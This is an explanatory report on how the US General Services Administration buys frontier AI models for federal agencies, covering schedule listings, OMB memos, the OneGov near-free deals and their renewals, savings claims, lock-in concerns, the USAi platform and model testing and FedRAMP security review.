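# The US General Services Administration and Federal Procurement of Frontier AI

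## How does the General Services Administration buy AI for the US government?

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the US government's shared purchasing agency. President Harry Truman created it in 1949 so that departments would not each have to buy their own desks and lease their own offices. GSA says it manages over 360 million rentable square feet of property and more than $110 billion in products and services under federal contracts. It also provides technology services to dozens of agencies. Since August 2025, it has been the main way civilian agencies get frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

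GSA's Federal Acquisition Service handles its contracts. Josh Gruenbaum was the service's commissioner when the AI purchases began. Thomas Shedd, an early advocate of wider AI use inside government, directed the Technology Transformation Services, GSA's in-house software group. Michael Rigas was GSA's acting administrator in August 2025, and Edward Forst later became administrator. All of these officials had to follow policy set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, which issues binding memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

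### One purchase, from listing to use

GSA's main tool is the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), a catalogue of contracts in which GSA has already agreed on prices and terms for commercial products. A company can sell a model through MAS by holding a contract itself or by using a reseller that holds one. GSA's contracting officers negotiate with whoever holds the contract.

A listing does not oblige anyone to buy, but it lets an agency buy faster by skipping the full open competition that it would otherwise have to run. Federal law counts an order from the schedule as a competitive purchase, provided that GSA keeps the schedule open to all responsible sellers and the order meets the government's needs at the lowest overall cost. GSA can also bargain for more than the standard terms. Under OneGov, a programme that it began in April 2025, it negotiates with software makers as if the whole government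 were one customer, and some of the resulting AI offers have been nearly free.

The agency then handles the purchase, often starting at GSA's *Buy SI* page. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which President Donald Trump ordered agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence" in September 2026, without changing existing laws, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). As of 25 November 2026, GSA refers buyers of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to resellers, while agencies can order Perplexity's product directly on GSA Advantage, the government's online store. State, local, territorial and tribal governments may buy Claude and ChatGPT on the same terms, but the Gemini, Grok and Perplexity offers are for federal agencies only.

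GSA advises buyers to define the problem before choosing a product, test the product with a small group of staff, find out where the data goes, and set usage limits because bills can grow quickly.

By statute, large agencies other than the Department of Defense may not enter an information technology contract until their own chief information officer has reviewed and approved it, as Young (2024) noted in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, OMB's purchasing memo under President Joe Biden. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the memo now in force, requires a security approval, called an "authorization to operate", from an appropriate agency official before anyone deploys an AI system that works as a federal information system. GSA also expects the cloud service behind the model to have, or be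 seeking, clearance from FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services as secure enough for government data.

GSA therefore sets prices and terms but does not decide which agency uses which model. Its rulebook also leaves that decision to each agency. Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, approved a rewrite of the rulebook in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. Under the rulebook, GSA's chief information officer approves AI for GSA's own staff. When GSA buys for another agency, that agency has to clear the purchase with its own chief information officer. Agencies can also get models without the special AI offers, and GSA reminds buyers that their existing software or cloud platforms may already include AI.

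GSA still has a good deal of influence, because a busy contracting officer will usually find it much easier to buy a listed model at a steep discount than an unlisted one at full price.

### GSA's AI work before 2025

GSA advised on AI for years before it began brokering chatbots. In 2019 it set up an AI Center of Excellence to lend specialists to other agencies, with the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as an early partner. Congress wrote the centre into law the following year. GSA's AI Community of Practice, also from 2019, brought together federal staff working on AI. By 2024 the community had a formal role in purchasing policy, as one of the bodies Young named for consultation on which contract clauses, templates and lessons agencies should share. By 2022 the centre had published an *AI Guide for Government*, a handbook for managers on data, staffing and choosing projects.

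GSA was more cautious about public chatbots. In June 2023 its chief information officer issued interim rules that blocked most access to them from GSA's network, though staff could request exceptions, and barred employees from entering non-public federal information. In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on safe and trustworthy AI that also required GSA to help agencies buy the technology. In response, GSA published a guide in April 2024 to acquiring generative AI and the specialised computing behind it, with questions for contracting officers to ask vendors. Presidential Innovation Fellows, whom GSA recruits from industry, and courses under the AI Training Act of 2022 added some expertise among staff.

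The last major policy was OMB's purchasing memo, M-24-18. Young signed it on 24 September 2024, and OMB released it on 3 October, as the law firm Covington (2024) reported in *OMB Releases Requirements for Responsible AI Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The memo first required agencies to identify, by 1 November, every contract for AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to make those contracts comply with its rules by 1 December.

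### New orders and new memos in 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 at the start of his second term. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under the order. Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, addressed those actions. It directed OMB to revise M-24-18 to fit a new policy of sustaining American "AI dominance" and gave White House advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

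OMB issued two replacement memos on 3 April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. It requires each agency to have a chief AI officer, an AI strategy and a public inventory of its AI uses, and to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. The memo defines this as AI whose output is the principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, access to government services or safety. According to ML Strategies, the safeguards include testing before deployment and an impact assessment. The National Law Review also lists human oversight, a remedy for people affected by a decision, and a duty to pause or stop uses that don't comply. Agencies may waive the safeguards but must publicly report and justify each waiver.

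These duties apply to particular uses of AI rather than to products. A chatbot that drafts meeting notes is low-risk, but the same chatbot becomes high-impact once an agency lets it effectively decide benefit claims. GSA cannot know how a buyer will use a product when it lists it, so the buying agency has to do much of the risk management.

M-25-22, Vought's memo, covers purchasing. It shares much of its text with M-24-18, and the differences are easiest to see side by side.

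| Subject | M-24-18 (Young, 2024) | M-25-22 (Vought, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | A single "high-impact" category |
| Serious AI incidents | Vendors disclose within 72 hours or in a timely manner, where practicable | No equivalent term |
| General-purpose generative AI | Vendors document training and adversarial tests, guard against harmful output and label realistic synthetic media | No equivalent terms; OMB is to write "playbooks" |
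| Independent testing | Agencies use their own test data and keep it from the vendor where practicable | Much the same |
| Agency data | No use in training public or commercial models without the agency's consent | Same rule, for non-public data |
| Lock-in | Portable data and models, knowledge transfer, clear pricing, no fees for taking data away | Portable data and models, knowledge transfer, clear pricing, plus steps for closing out a contract |
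| Competition | No bias towards proprietary over open-source models; detailed advice on small firms and new entrants | Search for new entrants; preference for American-made AI |

Brookings is right that there was continuity on data and lock-in. Vought even kept, in a footnote, Young's list of pricing practices that good vendors avoid, including minimum spends and "exclusive discounts" that push an agency's spending towards one supplier. That list was at odds with the series of special offers the government was about to accept.

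The continuity claim is much weaker for generative AI. Young set separate duties for general-purpose tools that serve many offices at once, expressly including tools that agencies obtain through Multiple Award Schedules. Vendors had to hand over documentation of their testing, and Young encouraged agencies to make it cover risks such as weapons information, false content and privacy leaks. Agencies had to compare the performance, cost, safety and security of the available products. Vought kept a general duty to test proposals where practicable and dropped the rest, although those duties were the part of the old memo most relevant to the tools GSA would list four months later. Vought also narrowed some smaller protections. For example, Young did not let contracts stop agencies from disclosing their test results, but Vought protects only "internally disclosing" them.

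The case for a shorter memo was that the old rules slowed agencies down. In a White House (2025) release on the two memos, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a widening gap in AI adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) offers some support for this, having found that AI guidance added to ordinary purchasing rules is hard for agencies and vendors to navigate, particularly on when in a purchase they should assess risk. That finding seems to support clarifying when a check should happen more than removing it, and the 72-hour incident term was hardly confusing.

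It is also hard to tell how Young's rules would have worked, because they were in force so briefly. They covered contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI from December 2024, but the general terms applied only to solicitations from 23 March 2025, eleven days before Vought rescinded the memo. Vought's terms applied to solicitations from 30 September 2025, so new solicitations for ordinary AI tools in the six months between fell under neither set of terms.

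Vought gave GSA 100 days to produce a plan for public guides to buying AI, and 200 days to set up an online repository where agencies could share contract language and negotiated prices. Young had only suggested that GSA explore such a repository.

### The action plan and the August 2025 listing

In July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which gave GSA the larger task of creating a "procurement toolbox". The toolbox would let any agency "easily choose among multiple models" while complying with privacy, data and transparency laws, according to The Hill's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic AI models added to government purchasing system*. GSA was also to lead a programme for sharing AI tools and use cases between agencies. GSA tied its next steps to the plan, including the launch of USAi, a platform where agencies can try and compare models from several companies.

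On 5 August 2025, GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule (MAS). xAI had announced Grok's addition the month before. Acting Administrator Michael Rigas presented the listing as a way to speed AI adoption across government, and GSA invited other approved AI providers to apply.

Gruenbaum said that GSA was "focused on" models that prioritized "truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias", a reference to the administration's new policy against ideological slant in the models it buys. In the announcement, neither Gruenbaum nor Rigas cited a test, score, threshold or outside evaluator. GSA may well have looked at more than it announced, but judging from its public statement, the listing shows that the companies had agreed to terms of sale and very little about how the models perform.

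Security clearance was also incomplete. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic worked around this by offering their models to agencies through cloud platforms such as Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services while they pursued FedRAMP accreditation. The listing also came during the six months between the two sets of OMB contract terms, so an agency that ordered in August had to rely mostly on its own officials, general purchasing and security law, and whatever GSA had negotiated.

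### A shorter rulebook

Meanwhile, the Trump administration was rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, under Executive Order 14275 of April 2025. Formal rulemaking is slow, so agencies have been adopting the new text through class deviations, which authorise them to depart from the codified rules before the public comment period. Bradley, the Commerce Department's senior procurement executive, sets out the changes in *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53*. Planners no longer need a written acquisition plan with prescribed elements, and buyers may choose their own methods of market research.

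The change to FAR Part 8 matters most for AI. It moves the procedures for ordering from GSA's schedules out of the government-wide FAR and into GSA's own regulation, and cuts them to what Bradley calls "only the essential requirements". Part 8 also creates a class of "required use" contracts, which OMB's Office of Federal Procurement Policy, not GSA, will designate. If that office designated an AI contract, agencies would have less freedom to choose where to buy.

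GSA's own rewrite goes further in the same direction. Koses signed the first parts on 15 January 2026, and GSA's contracting staff had to use them by 16 March. Public comment is to follow. The part on information technology is now three short paragraphs about which chief information officer must approve what. It doesn't cover training data, testing or changes to a model after the sale. Those matters depend on the OMB memos and the wording of each contract, and GSA has drafted its own AI clause for use in contracts.

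## What did agencies get from the near-free AI deals, and what replaced them?

Through OneGov, agencies got about a year of access to several leading chatbots for a dollar or less per product. OpenAI's offer ended in September 2026 and Anthropic's a month later. Agencies now pay both companies discounted rates based on usage. Google's and xAI's offers remain nearly free until early 2027.

### One buyer

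Before OneGov, agencies negotiated separately for the same software and often paid different prices. Now GSA bargains once for all of them, ideally with the company that makes the product. According to GSA's *OneGov IT*, a guide for buyers and sellers, dealing directly with makers removes the reseller's markup and clarifies who is responsible for support.

Many of the early deals went through Carahsoft, a large reseller that already held a schedule contract. Lawrence Hale, a senior GSA technology official, explained in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* that getting a big software maker onto the schedule "takes time". In November 2025, Perplexity, an AI search company, became the first AI platform to sign directly with GSA. Agencies still place their own orders, and GSA expects them to get quotes and document their choices as usual.

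Mike Horton, the Transportation Department's former acting chief AI officer, doubts that one agreement can suit every agency. He told FedScoop that a contractor's statement of work should fit his agency's needs and that he should be able to enforce it himself. Hale replied that GSA settles prices, terms and accountability at the start, and agencies then work directly with the AI's maker.

### What a dollar bought

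GSA announced its OpenAI deal on 6 August 2025, the day after it added ChatGPT to the schedule. Anthropic soon matched OpenAI's price, and Google and xAI undercut it.

| Company and product | Announced | Original price | Eligible buyers | Original end date | Terms at 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | 6 August 2025 | $1 per agency | Federal agencies | 13 August 2026 | 50% off tokens until 31 December 2028 |
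| Anthropic: Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government | August 2025 | $1 per agency | Executive, legislative and judicial branches | 10 August 2026 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google: Gemini for Government | August 2025 | $0.47 per agency | Federal agencies | End of 2026 | $0.47 per agency until 28 February 2027 |
| xAI: Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | $0.42 per agency | Federal agencies | March 2027 | Unchanged |

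The Claude price was per agency. GSA offered "Access for $1 Per Agency" when it announced the deal, and Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, the reseller's order page, also lists a price per organisation. Some journalists later reported the price as $1 per user, including Robles (2026), in *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*, and Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. At that price, a department with 50,000 staff would have paid $50,000. GSA may have caused the confusion itself. By May 2026 its OneGov page listed ChatGPT at "$1 per User", although GSA had originally priced that per agency too.

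xAI charged each participating department, agency or bureau a single payment of 42 cents, which covered every federal employee in it.

Google offered the broadest package, which included enterprise search, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM, and software for building AI agents, which carry out tasks with less step-by-step direction. OpenAI offered training, Anthropic offered technical support, and xAI committed engineers to help agencies get started.

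The cheap versions also had limits. GSA promised "frontier models" in the Claude deal, but Carahsoft sold access only to Haiku and Sonnet, not Anthropic's larger Opus models. OpenAI promised unlimited use of its advanced models for only 60 days. xAI reserved higher usage limits and a version aligned with FedRAMP's security rules for a separate enterprise subscription. Congress and the courts could get Claude at the same price but had to order it through their own contracts.

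GSA made similar deals with other companies. Perplexity charges 25 cents per agency until March 2027. Meta agreed to discount access to its open-source models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says*. Microsoft made its Copilot assistant free for a year as part of a larger set of discounts on office and cloud software.

The end date of the Gemini offer changed several times. GSA first described the offer as valid through 2026, but by August 2026 FedScoop reported that it would expire in September. Google then extended it to 15 November and again to 28 February 2027. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported the second extension three days after the first had lapsed.

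### Paying by the token

GSA announced OpenAI's new terms in September 2026. Agencies get 50% off the price of tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure use. They pay no platform fee and don't have to commit to a minimum spend. OpenAI also waives its licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

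Anthropic extended its $1 offer to the end of October, then made a similar switch. Its *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes a 40% discount, with no minimum spend, on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the programming interface that agencies use to build Claude into their own software.

An agency with 10,000 staff who each use $10 of tokens a month at list price would owe $1.2 million a year before discounts. It would pay $600,000 with OpenAI's discount and $720,000 with Anthropic's. Under either of the old deals, it would have paid $1. OpenAI also waives a monthly fee of $15 per user, which would otherwise add $1.8 million a year.

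A few heavy users can sharply raise an agency's bill. If 500 of those employees start running AI agents that each consume $500 of tokens a month, the agency's annual bill at 50% off rises from $600,000 to $2.07 million. Tracy Woo of the research firm Forrester has warned that a small group of "power users" can account for a disproportionate share of costs. Wilkinson also cites a complaint by Gartner, another research firm, that customers cannot predict their costs because vendors reveal too little about how they count and bill tokens. But an agency whose staff rarely use the tool will pay very little, whereas a per-user subscription would charge it for every idle account.

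GSA calls the OpenAI terms "stable, discounted pricing", but a stable percentage off the list price doesn't fix the price itself. An agency could pay more if its staff moved to a more expensive model or, unless the contract also caps list prices, if OpenAI raised them.

### How much did the government save?

By September 2026, GSA put OneGov's savings since its launch at about $1.68 billion. It attributed about $1.4 billion of this to AI agreements that had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, which works out to about $400 per employee. GSA's announcement gave no estimate of what agencies would have spent without the deals, so the savings are hard to check.

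Past spending is one possible baseline for measuring savings. GSA's deputy administrator, Mike Lynch, told MeriTalk that OneGov had removed "about 90% of the spend that was happening". That comparison makes sense for software agencies had been buying for years, but much less for chatbots, since GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, has described many agencies as having had only "early, light contact" with some AI tools before the deals.

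GSA may instead have used list prices. A saving of $400 a year is about $33 a month, roughly what a business chatbot subscription costs, so the $1.4 billion could be something like a list price multiplied by the number of people with access. If so, the figure mostly measures the retail value of what the companies gave away. A better test, which former GSA administrator Emily Murphy suggested to FedScoop, is that a deal is good only if you get something you need for less than you were willing to pay. Agencies probably would not have paid $400 for each of those employees, many of whom may never have opened the product.

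The running totals are hard to reconcile, too. Edwards (2026), in *Mike Lynch*, put OneGov's total estimated savings at $1.2 billion in mid-July. Four weeks later Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, credited the AI offers alone with $1.4 billion, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). Savings may have jumped, or GSA may have changed how it counted them. Vendors' forecasts deserve at least as much caution. In Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that the company's deal would save more than $3 billion in its first year. A year later, GSA's total for all OneGov deals was little more than half that.

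The access figure of 3.5 million is more than the entire civilian federal workforce, so GSA must be including military personnel or counting some people more than once. The figure also doesn't measure use. In May 2026 Smeltzer said agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offerings, making the technology available to about 3.4 million people. That averages around 28,000 people per order, which suggests a few large orders account for most of the access.

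OpenAI's figures also don't clearly separate users from people with access. In August 2026, a spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had over 1 million users across federal, state and local government. In September, OpenAI said over 1 million government employees had access.

Anthropic has published more about use. It counts about 500 federal, state and local organisations as Claude users. It also reports that weekly active users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold between February and October 2026, and that usage in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. This is good evidence that use is growing, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of federal users, and a small increase can produce a large multiple if the starting number is low. The February starting point is especially hard to interpret because the government removed Anthropic's products from its buying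 channels in 2026 and later restored them.

There is less evidence about what this use achieved. Geoffrey Sage, a procurement official at NASA, said OneGov had been "tremendous" for proving value. Anthropic's examples include a pilot with 34 developers in Utah's state government, 71% of whom reported saving at least 20 hours by the end of four weeks. In another, a federal security team used Claude Mythos to find and patch a serious flaw that a human test had missed a month earlier. Both examples are encouraging, but neither shows what the dollar deal accomplished, because Utah is a state government and the deal did not include Mythos.

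### Dependence, competition and influence

Critics worry that vendors set the low prices to make agencies dependent on their products. "They’re trying to lock me into their product," Horton told FedScoop. He expected agencies to build their workflows around a chatbot and then find, when the price rose, that removing it was too slow and difficult.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks habit keeps people on an AI tool more than technical barriers do. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she says most people stay because moving is "such a pain", and that she would weep if she had to delete the Claude account that holds her projects. Staff may also turn to unapproved tools if their agency cancels a popular chatbot. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported already using unapproved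 tools.

Tillipman also points to a warning in the Federal Acquisition Regulation about "buying-in", which means offering a price below cost in the hope of recovering the loss through later changes or follow-on contracts. Below-cost prices aren't automatically illegal, but they risk leaving the government with less bargaining power when it needs to renew. Tillipman therefore urged agencies to settle terms and build up the ability to walk away while the promotions were still running.

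Smaller rivals can hardly compete with a product that costs a dollar. Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells AI tools to government, challenged the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google deals before the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, which also hears disputes over federal contracts. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) lists its objections, including alleged breaches of pricing, competition and security rules and a risk of lock-in. Ask Sage also argued that advertising a very low first-year price without clear later prices could reduce competition, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*.

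GAO never decided whether these claims were true. In December 2025 it dismissed the protests against the two $1 deals because GSA had made the deals by modifying Carahsoft's existing contract. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) treats such changes as contract administration, which GAO does not review. GAO also found that Ask Sage lacked standing because it had not bid for the contract, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). As long as GSA adds such a deal to a reseller's contract, rivals now have little chance of challenging it at GAO, however low the price.

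Shadid argues in *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* that the companies are also buying influence. He compares them with Palantir and SpaceX, which used cheap pilots to enter the government market, then gained large contracts and a say in standards. This is plausible but much harder to establish than dependence. Technology executives had spent months cultivating the Trump White House before the deals, so it would be hard to tell whether a discount contributed to a later decision in their favour.

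### Microsoft's free upgrades

The best-documented precedent is an offer Microsoft made under President Joe Biden. In 2021 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services to improve the government's digital security, and the company offered agencies a security upgrade free for a limited time. ProPublica found that when the trials ended, much of the government kept the upgrades and began paying higher subscription fees, which opened the way to billions of dollars in future sales. These customers included the Defense Department, which had resisted the upgrades for years because of their cost. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, told ProPublica that the offer got the government "hooked on Azure", Microsoft's cloud service.

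Legal experts told ProPublica that the arrangement sidestepped, and possibly violated, laws that generally bar gifts from contractors and require open competition. Microsoft says it acted ethically and lawfully, and that its only goal was to protect agencies from sophisticated foreign attackers. ProPublica has since compared the arrangement to the ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok offers, advising the government to "be wary of freebies".

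The comparison is a fair warning, but Microsoft was upgrading a suite that agencies already relied on, and dropping the upgrade would have meant giving up security features. Someone who uses a chatbot to summarise documents can switch to a competitor fairly easily. Switching gets harder once an agency has connected the chatbot to its files and built agents on it, as vendors are encouraging agencies to do. Microsoft's own OneGov deal is closest to the precedent, with a free year of Copilot and 70% off for agencies that move from its G3 licence to the more expensive G5.

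### What the renewals show

GSA tells critics that the cheap offers were trials. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its Federal Acquisition Service, said in September 2026 that agencies had wanted to try new technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". Hale said GSA had deliberately set time limits on the early deals. GSA also denies that OneGov creates lock-in, saying agencies remain free to choose among products. At the original prices, an agency could have tried all four companies' models for $2.89. Smeltzer says some agencies used the offers as a basis for negotiating their own contracts outside GSA.

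GSA has a good point about trials, but a useful trial should also let the customer learn what the product will cost afterwards. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were due to expire in September 2026, and in August FedScoop could find no public renewal plan for any of them. Carahsoft told Gemini customers that they would have to renew at a per-user price, but did not publish the price. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had said in December 2025 that he expected vendors to use data from the trial period to justify what they charged next. Agencies therefore spent the year getting used to products without knowing their future price, much as Tillipman had feared.

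The new terms are better than she predicted in one respect. She wrote that agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal", yet GSA obtained large discounts, no minimum spend and more than two years of coverage. An agency can stop using ChatGPT or Claude without owing anything for unused access. According to Lawfare, GSA's draft AI clause is also meant to make it easier to move data between vendors. How good the discounts are depends on what other large customers pay, which the companies rarely disclose. OpenAI's head of government sales has said that big departments would probably get better prices than a commercial customer anyway.

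The renewals do less to ease small companies' concerns about competition. GSA did not sign its first direct OneGov contract with a small business until October 2026, a year and a half into the programme, Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*. The Maryland firm, (US)AI, is unrelated to GSA's USAi platform. GSA has also added CORAS, which makes AI agents, but adding vendors doesn't address the complaint that the largest ones could afford to give their products away for a year.

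Anthropic evidently expects agencies to keep using Claude at the higher price, since it estimates that its new discounts will save the government $1 billion. If that figure reflects only the 40% discount, the government would pay Anthropic $1.5 billion for use worth $2.5 billion at list price. Agencies could spend that much because they tried the product and found it useful, as GSA believes, or because they can no longer do without it, as critics believe. Data on how many agencies switched or cancelled would help show which explanation is right.

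An agency unhappy with what it pays for ChatGPT can still get Gemini for 47 cents, but the Google, xAI and Perplexity offers expire in February and March 2027.

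## How are models tested and secured before agencies use them?

Models offered to agencies can go through two separate checks. GSA tests how a model behaves before adding it to USAi, its platform for trying out AI, and FedRAMP reviews the security of the cloud service that runs the model. An agency can order a model before either check is complete, but one of its officials must approve the system before anyone deploys it.

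### GSAi, the in-house chatbot

USAi grew out of GSAi, a chatbot GSA made for its own staff. About 150 employees tried it in a February 2025 pilot, and around 1,500 had access by early March, according to Fortune (2025), which cites reporting by Wired. The chatbot had been in development for months before the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, sped up its release. Staff could choose between two Claude models and Meta's Llama 3.2. Engadget's *DOGE has reportedly started rolling out a custom chatbot* quotes an internal memo suggesting staff use it to "draft emails, create talking points, summarize text, write code". GSA ultimately wanted to use it to analyse contracts and procurement data.

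GSA was cutting its workforce at the same time, and had already let more than 1,000 people go. In February, Thomas Shedd told his technology group that he wanted AI coding agents for every agency and a central store of contracts for analysis. 404 Media's *GitHub is Leaking Trump's Plans to 'Accelerate' AI Across Government* reports that employees described the internal reaction as "pretty unanimously negative". They worried that AI would introduce security flaws into government code or recommend cancelling critical contracts.

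*Learning about GSA employees' GenAI usage and support needs*, from GSA's Office of Evaluation Sciences, counted 3,959 users of the chatbot in the five weeks after 21 March, about 35% of the agency. By July, GSA's acting head, Stephen Ehikian, said nearly half of the workforce used it daily, according to FedScoop's *GSA acting head says nearly half of agency workforce is using GSAi*.

GSA said it built its own tool, GSAi, because commercial ones "may not meet the security and privacy requirements necessary for government use", according to The Jackpot's *Amid Job Cuts, DOGE Accelerates Rollout of AI Tool*. But GSAi itself ran on commercial models, so GSA's concern was presumably about sending government data to the companies' own services, not about the models themselves.

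### From leaked code to USAi

In June 2025, 404 Media found an early version of the website AI.gov in code that GSA had posted publicly on GitHub. GSA planned to launch the site on 4 July. It offered a chatbot and an application programming interface (API), which lets an agency's own software send requests to a model. The API was to connect to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the code also contained work on Amazon's Bedrock service and Meta's Llama. A third tool, the "console", would show managers how much their teams used AI and which models they preferred. PYMNTS noticed that Musk's model, Grok, was missing.

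GSA launched much the same product under the name USAi on 14 August 2025, free of charge and still without Grok. It kept the chatbot, API and console. The leaked page advertised "Three powerful AI tools. One integrated platform." USAi's home page, *Accelerating trusted SI adoption across government*, still uses almost the same words. According to 404 Media, Shedd had pushed for tools that the rest of government would have to use, but agencies can choose whether to join USAi.

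### How an agency uses USAi

An agency starts with a call and a demonstration, then signs a memorandum of understanding with GSA. GSA sets up a separate environment for the agency, as described in GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*. This is especially useful to small agencies. One told GSA it could not have had these capabilities otherwise.

The agency's staff can then choose among several companies' models. USAi launched with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and by April 2026 it also offered models from Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026). GSA withdrew Anthropic's models for part of 2026.

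GSA evaluates each model in three ways before making it available, an official explained in FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. It checks for harmful output such as hate speech, measures how well the model answers questions, and has testers try to break it (red-teaming). Agency administrators can see the results in the console and compare models on cost, speed, usability and bias. They can also use GSA's benchmarks to build tests for their own work.

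According to GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, USAi records prompts, responses, uploaded documents, web searches, ratings, locations, clicks and API calls. Administrators at the user's agency can read these records for a limited period before the system deletes them. The companies that make the models cannot see prompts, responses or documents, because GSA runs the models on FedRAMP-authorised cloud infrastructure.

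The usage records also help an agency decide what to buy. In FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025), Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described a "crossover point" at which a flat price per user becomes cheaper than paying by the token. For example, Anthropic has listed Claude for Government at $60 per user per month with no charge for tokens, and Claude Enterprise at $20 plus tokens. The flat rate is cheaper for anyone who uses more than $40 of tokens a month. An agency can learn from USAi how many of its staff would exceed that amount, then order a product through the usual federal channels or stay on USAi.

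Even after a good trial on USAi, an agency has to check security again for the product it buys. The trial tests a model inside GSA's software and on infrastructure GSA chose. If the agency then orders ChatGPT Enterprise, it gets OpenAI's software, which has different features and sends data by a different route. The trial is still useful for finding out which model writes the best summaries.

The number of agencies that have gone through this process is unclear. Whitman said in December 2025 that GSA had rolled out USAi to more than 20, but GSA reported 15 in its budget request the following April, with others on a waiting list. According to MeriTalk, GSA's deputy administrator, Mike Lynch, put the number at more than 25 in June 2026 and planned to add 60 by the end of the year.

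### What USAi costs now

GSA ended the free trial in September 2026. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their model use, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). GSA did not give a price when it made the change, but later promised on its *Partnerships* page for USAi that rates would come "soon".

Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argued in an October 2026 webinar that USAi saves agencies months of work on purchasing, testing and security approval, though he did not address the fee directly. In *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026), he calls this "the boring work." The fee could be worth paying for a small agency with few specialists, but it is harder to justify for an agency that only wants a chatbot, since Gemini is still almost free. GSA can't yet quantify the benefits. FedScoop reported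 that in May 2026 Whitman told an audience "the big issue" was how to calculate the return on AI.

### Who checks GSA's tests?

In March 2026 GSA brought in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI agreed to provide testing tools and advice on testing methods. It will help GSA evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and test models in real federal work. GSA and NIST will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

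This could fix a weakness, because a benefits office can learn very little from a general benchmark score about whether a model can summarise its case files correctly. But the announcement contains no minimum score for models and no promise to publish results. As of early December 2026, neither GSA nor CAISI appears to have published results for any model under the agreement.

In an April 2026 review of federal AI purchasing, GAO reported that GSA's USAi team had run reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts for models, according to GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* adds that the team had also written contract terms that set out who owns the data and limit vendors' access to chats. This is the best outside evidence that GSA tests models before committing to them,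 but it doesn't show how well the models performed.

### What FedRAMP covers

FedRAMP assesses whether a cloud service protects government data. Reviewers check its security, including who can get into the system, how the provider encrypts data and how it responds to an attack. FedRAMP's security levels, long called Low, Moderate and High, reflect how much harm a breach could do. FedRAMP now calls them Classes B, C and D, and has added a Class A for providers working towards a higher class, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). It also issues "certifications" instead of "authorizations", to avoid confusion with the separate approval that each agency must give.

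FedRAMP assesses the security of cloud services, not whether a model gives accurate answers, treats people fairly or refuses dangerous requests. Anthropic tells government customers that its models are only "software components" running inside the cloud services that FedRAMP certifies. A chatbot could therefore invent legal citations even if it runs on a service with the highest security rating.

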